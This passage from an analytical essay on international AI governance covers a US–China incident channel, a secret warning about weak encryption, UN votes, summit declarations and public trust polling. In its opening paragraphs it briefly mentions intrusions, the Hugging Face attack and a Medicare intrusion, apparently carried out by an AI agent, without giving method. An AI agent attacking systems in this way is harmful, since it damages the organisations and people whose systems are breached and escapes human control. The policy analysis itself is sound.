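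The OpenAI cases suggest that a government may be unable to explain an attack promptly. Washington could not have given a truthful explanation of the Hugging Face attack before 20 July, a week after it ended, because OpenAI had not yet worked out what had happened. For the Medicare intrusion, the earliest date was around 11 August. Better monitoring and a rule that companies must alert their own government within a day or two of finding an intrusion would make a warning channel between governments more useful. Sharing records of what the agent did would make a claim of accident easier to believe, but could reveal how the attack worked.

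Past crises also support the sceptics. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call about the Chinese balloon that the United States had just shot down. A government that wants to show anger may choose not to answer, even if the connection is good. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, thought the channel would be easy to achieve but doubted whether the two governments would use it well.

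The leaders may also have mainly wanted something to announce. China's list of eight results from the September summit also includes the lease of two giant pandas to a zoo in Atlanta. But the two militaries agreed at the same time to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the new working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability last beyond the leaders' personal relationship, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). The channel would look less symbolic if the governments named contacts, rehearsed a call and used it for a minor incident before a serious one.

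### Dominance, equality or fear

American dominance partly explains how the channel came about. The United States proposed it, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead made him more willing to hold talks. This fits the idea that a country with a secure lead can cooperate without endangering it. But the same confidence made Trump unwilling to share more, and the United States does not appear to have paid for anything China needed.

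There is little sign that Washington coerced China either. The channel required so little of China that pressure was hardly needed, and Beijing had publicly supported government talks since May. China kept talking after the new chip restrictions, though perhaps in the hope of softening them.

Two countries do not seem to need equal power to set up a channel for warning each other. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States had several times as many nuclear warheads but each country could do the other terrible harm. An AI accident between the United States and China could likewise be dangerous even if Chinese AI does not match American AI.

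The timing gives some support to the idea that shared fear led to cooperation. The May talks produced only a promise of dialogue, and the incident channel became public two months after the Hugging Face attack. However, both governments also wanted a calm summit and an extension of their trade truce, so the attack may have given them a suitable subject more than a reason to cooperate. The small commitment involved probably mattered as much as the fear, as it did for the duty to warn that followed Chernobyl.

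Only the two countries that built the channel can use it. Neither text mentions passing a warning to a third country, so Australia and Malaysia would gain only indirectly, from a lower risk of conflict between the two powers.

### A secret warning about encryption

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the American government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

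The companies saw no immediate threat to the public. They said the weaknesses did not affect newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers, and both moved up their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027. Three days earlier, the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, had urged operators of the country's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" the same change. The Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard that protects online finance.

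The United States told Britain about the discovery. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), the British cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use. It is unclear what the United States told its other allies, or whether it told China anything through the new channel. The agreement does not define "incident", so a weakness that nobody has exploited may not count as one.

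There is a good argument for keeping the methods secret, since anyone who learned them could attack systems that still use the old algorithms. The advice to switch is useful without the methods and available to everyone, so in that respect the warning was a public good. The technical details were a club good, and the American government strongly influenced who received them.

Other governments have two reasons to be uneasy about this. A government that knows which algorithms are weak can protect its most important systems first, while others have to guess. It might also be able to read foreign messages until everyone else has switched algorithms, so its intelligence agencies would gain from a late or vague warning. There is no public evidence that Washington has used the discovery in this way.

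Non-allied states may also hesitate to follow American advice on encryption. In 2013, newspapers citing leaked documents reported that the National Security Agency had promoted a flawed method for generating random numbers, which NIST, the American standards agency, had included in its guidance. NIST withdrew the method the next year. It developed its newer quantum-resistant standards through an open international competition, so researchers anywhere can examine them. China began collecting proposals for its own quantum-resistant algorithms in 2025 and could act on the warning without adopting the American ones.

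## Votes, rival institutions and public opinion

A warning about weak encryption helps only if other governments believe it, and an American test standard is useful abroad only if others adopt it. Ikenberry argued that a leading state needs less force to maintain its order when weaker states accept that order. Acceptance is hard to measure, but evidence comes from how governments vote at the United Nations (UN), which declarations they sign and which organisations they join, and from surveys of public opinion.

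### From consensus to recorded votes

The UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote, adopted its first resolution on AI in March 2024. The United States drafted it, and more than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored it. It called for safe and trustworthy AI that would also help poorer countries develop. In July 2024, China presented a text, supported by 140 countries, on helping developing countries build up their own AI, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026).

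Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) note in *Network architecture for global AI policy* that the United States and China supported each other's resolutions while their direct cooperation on AI remained tentative and narrow. Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support* reported that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, also used the occasion to attack planned American limits on investment in Chinese AI.

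The last broad agreement came in August 2025. The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus, according to *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations. The United States voted against all five later texts in this table.

| Text | Led by | For–against–abstaining | America's allies |
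|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AI for development (March 2024) | United States | No vote | Joined the consensus |
| Building AI capacity (July 2024) | China | No vote | Joined the consensus |
| Panel and dialogue (August 2025) | Spain and Costa Rica | No vote | Joined the consensus |
| Military AI (December 2025) | Netherlands and South Korea | 167–5–5 | Nearly all for |
| Autonomous weapons (December 2025) | Austria | 164–6–7 | Mostly for; Poland and Türkiye abstained |
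| AI in nuclear command (December 2025) | Mexico and others | 118–9–44 | Britain and France against; Japan abstained in committee |
| Members of the panel (February 2026) | UN Secretary-General | 117–2–2 | Mostly for |
| AI and development (November 2026, in committee) | Russia | 79–57–47 | Mostly against |

### How allies voted

The Netherlands and South Korea, both treaty allies of the United States, wrote the resolution on military AI and first proposed it in 2024, as the Dutch delegate recalled in a United Nations debate. The United States supported that version but opposed a similar one a year later, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted against the later text. No other NATO member and no US treaty ally in Asia joined the United States in opposing it, and none abstained.

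The vote on the panel's 40 members was even more lopsided, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting no. The United States had demanded a recorded vote and called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour alongside Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Cyprus welcomed the panel on behalf of the EU, Australia, Canada, Israel, South Korea and others.

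But 72 members cast no vote. Some may have stayed away to avoid offending Washington, and others may not have had a delegate in the room.

US allies sided with Washington against a resolution on civilian AI that Russia proposed in November 2026 with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. In the draft, the sponsors warned against letting a handful of companies and states monopolise AI. Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar voted for it, according to Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026). The EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and Norway opposed it.

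Their reasons differed from the American one. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the United States accused the draft of favouring particular technologies. Canada's objections were mainly procedural, and the EU thought the draft would prejudge a separate UN process. Russia won the vote with the support of fewer than half of the participating countries. (Russian news reports give 42 abstentions instead of 47, but support was below half on either count.) The full Assembly was due to consider the text in December.

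Allies therefore seem to have voted more on the merits of each text and who proposed it than on what Washington wanted. Support from non-allied states was also conditional. Mexico voted for the Russian draft but asked others to respect the mandates of the existing panel and dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured money for poorer countries to take part properly in the next dialogue.

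The American votes are also partly about the UN itself. In November 2025, only Argentina joined the United States in opposing a resolution on digital technology for development, according to a United Nations voting record. Washington alone opposed a text on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and it voted against one on sand and dust storms because that text mentioned meetings in Tehran. Since the United States votes no this often, its votes don't necessarily mean that it is isolated on AI in particular.

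### What a vote commits a government to

Votes in the General Assembly do not bind anyone, so a government can support a text it does not intend to follow, or oppose one it agrees with. The resolution on nuclear command demanded that humans keep control of nuclear weapons systems that include AI. The United States, Britain, France, Russia and five other states voted against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Yet Biden and Xi had affirmed much the same principle a year earlier. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons, so the vote divided states more by whether they had such weapons than by their alliances. Japan, which depends on American nuclear protection, abstained in committee, saying it had weighed AI's opportunities against its risks, according to Transcend Media Service's *UN Committee Adopts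 Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems*.

Negotiations on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input, show how little a large majority can achieve. In autumn 2026, 163 states supported a resolution on them, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. In November, the 128 members of the relevant weapons convention, any of which can block a decision, met in Geneva. Nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The members agreed only to work towards an accord by 2028 and left open whether it would be enforceable.

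Russia could have blocked this treaty as effectively as the United States, so being a hegemon gave Washington no extra power to stop it. A majority also could not outvote the few states whose restraint matters most for dangerous AI capabilities.

### The declarations of Paris and New Delhi

Governments have also signed declarations at a series of AI summits that began in Britain in 2023. About 60 countries signed the Paris summit's statement in February 2025, which called for inclusive and sustainable AI. China and India signed it, as did most of America's large allies, including France, Germany, Japan, Canada, Australia and South Korea. The United States and Britain refused. Britain said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

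More than 80 countries signed the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026, this time including the United States, Britain and China. The American delegation still rejected global governance of AI at the summit, and the declaration relied on voluntary cooperation. New Delhi drew more signatures than the earlier summit, but the declaration's wording had made it easier to sign. A non-allied host can evidently get the United States and China to sign the same declaration if it commits them to little.

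### Why Washington refuses global rules

After the 2025 vote on military AI, the United States promised in its *Explanation of vote* to reject every UN effort to assert control over AI. It argued that such control would violate national sovereignty, hold back innovation and constrain American troops. The resolution itself mainly arranged a discussion, so the American objection was to where such talks might lead. The resulting three-day exchange of views, held in Geneva in June 2026, was the first UN meeting on military AI, as Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*.

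Trump gave another reason in September 2026, when he told the UN that the United States was far ahead of China and everyone else in AI and intended to stay there. At a Security Council meeting that month, the American representative opposed handing responsibility for AI to international organisations. Fu Cong replied that some major powers wanted to preserve their superiority through monopoly and "digital hegemony", according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026).

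In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump again opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he accepted that AI had harmful elements that needed careful management. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, according to the Chinese account of his meeting with Xi, Trump also called for cooperation. The article describes no agreed safety mechanism.

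This fits the bargaining model in which a leader does so well alone that it would rather have no common rule than accept someone else's. Kindleberger's leader would instead be building institutions. The United States has still offered to discuss military AI outside the UN, helped write the evaluation network's guidance and proposed the incident channel with China. It has more influence in all of these settings than in an assembly where it has one vote out of 193. Large states chose their forums in the same way in Drezner's cases of drug patents and finance.

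China, too, has self-interested reasons for supporting the UN. Many developing countries want access to technology and resent American export controls, so China can expect a friendlier majority at the UN. Wider rules might also slow the leading country more than the countries trying to catch up.

### Institutions without American leadership

The UN panel can assess research, but it cannot test an unreleased model or order a company to do anything. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity until February 2029 and produce a yearly report on AI's risks, opportunities and effects. Britain urged them to publish how they would handle evidence and settle disagreements. Ukraine questioned the Russian nominee's links to state institutions, including a state-owned bank. These concerns are reasonable because the panel's influence depends entirely on its credibility. If it stays credible, non-allied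 governments will have a source of advice on frontier AI that does not depend on Washington or Beijing, though American companies will still hold much of the best evidence.

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries. Estonia, a NATO member, and El Salvador chaired the meeting and then published a summary of the discussions, whose main themes included unequal access to AI, infrastructure, human rights and child protection. According to eTrade for all, the next meeting is due in New York in 2027, where the panel should also present its report.

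Attendance on this scale shows that governments want a forum even if the leading state objects to it. But two days of talks among 163 delegations cannot settle who may use a dangerous model, and the chairs' summary binds no one. The dialogue is better suited to finding out what non-allied states want before someone else drafts the rules. Their attendance depends on money, as Zambia complained. States have founded this institution without the hegemon, but they will not have shown that they can sustain it unless richer members other than the United States pay.

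Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a Chinese-led report, presents it as one of China's contributions to global governance but recommends a system centred on the UN. The UN could give the work legitimacy while the new organisation provides training, technical standards and access to models. The two could also compete, because a host government has more influence over an organisation's agenda than one member has over the General Assembly's.

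The organisation's membership will be better evidence than its founding speeches of whether governments accept it willingly. If it attracts mainly governments that already depend on Chinese technology, it may resemble the American-led arrangements that China criticises. Willing acceptance would be more evident if India or several American allies joined and obtained changes to Chinese drafts. The organisation would do most to address dangerous capabilities if it persuaded Chinese developers to hold back risky models, but this would conflict with the promise of wider access that makes it attractive.

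Regional groups have also written frameworks for AI. A University of Cambridge study examined 327 documents published between 2015 and 2024 from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the African Union and the G20. *Global majority is building international AI governance through cooperation, not competition* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2025) summarises the study's argument that different rules can serve the same purpose. To make AI fairer and more accountable, for example, Asia-Pacific countries use supervised trials, Southeast Asian countries require safeguards in algorithms, and the African Union seeks more representative data. The researchers also think ASEAN gains influence by hosting talks that the United States, China and India all have to join.

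The study only partly supports Keohane's view that states can organise useful work without a leader's plan. The United States belongs to both APEC and the G20, so neither is an example of a regime that works without it. Official documents and press releases are better evidence of what governments intended than of whether anyone became safer. Different rules can coexist more easily for fairness in hiring or lending than for dangerous capabilities, which remain a weakest-link problem.

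Kerry and colleagues favour such a patchwork over a central agency. They argue that many overlapping bodies can adapt quickly, and that if one fails, the others can carry on. Talks and research have indeed continued since Washington stepped back. But Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that states keep control of decisions and mostly make non-binding commitments. More bodies of this kind would not stop a determined developer.

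### Whom the public trusts

In early 2025, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted various powers to regulate AI effectively. It interviewed about 28,000 adults outside the United States and a separate sample of Americans. The figures below are medians across countries.

| Power | Trust it to regulate AI well | Do not |
|---|---|---|
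| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

The EU is the most trusted power but has few frontier models of its own, so leadership in the technology does not bring matching confidence in a government's rules. However, the EU's advantage comes partly from the sample, since nine of the 25 countries surveyed are EU members whose citizens were judging their own institutions.

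The medians also describe allies better than non-allied states, because 15 of the 24 foreign countries belong to NATO or have a defence treaty with the United States in Asia or the Pacific. Distrust of American regulation was therefore common among people whose governments rely on American protection. The survey did not include China, Singapore or Malaysia, although their governments' choices matter greatly for AI.

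People's trust in their own governments to regulate AI varied more. It was 89% in India and 74% in Indonesia, neither of which is an American ally, but only 22% in Greece, a NATO member. Americans were divided, with 44% trusting their government and 47% not. The Indian and Indonesian governments could probably count on public support for national rules, which might make them less willing to adopt foreign ones. High trust may also reflect enthusiasm for the government in general, since few respondents will have known much about AI law.

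Pew finished its interviews more than a year before the United States cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models, so the survey cannot show how people reacted to the cutoff. Trust also does not predict compliance. Singapore and Malaysia went along with the new American chip rule because they needed the chips, regardless of what their citizens thought of American regulation. Public opinion is more likely to matter when a government has a choice, such as whether to buy a European, American or Chinese model, or whether to pay for a substitute that would make the next American rule easier to refuse.
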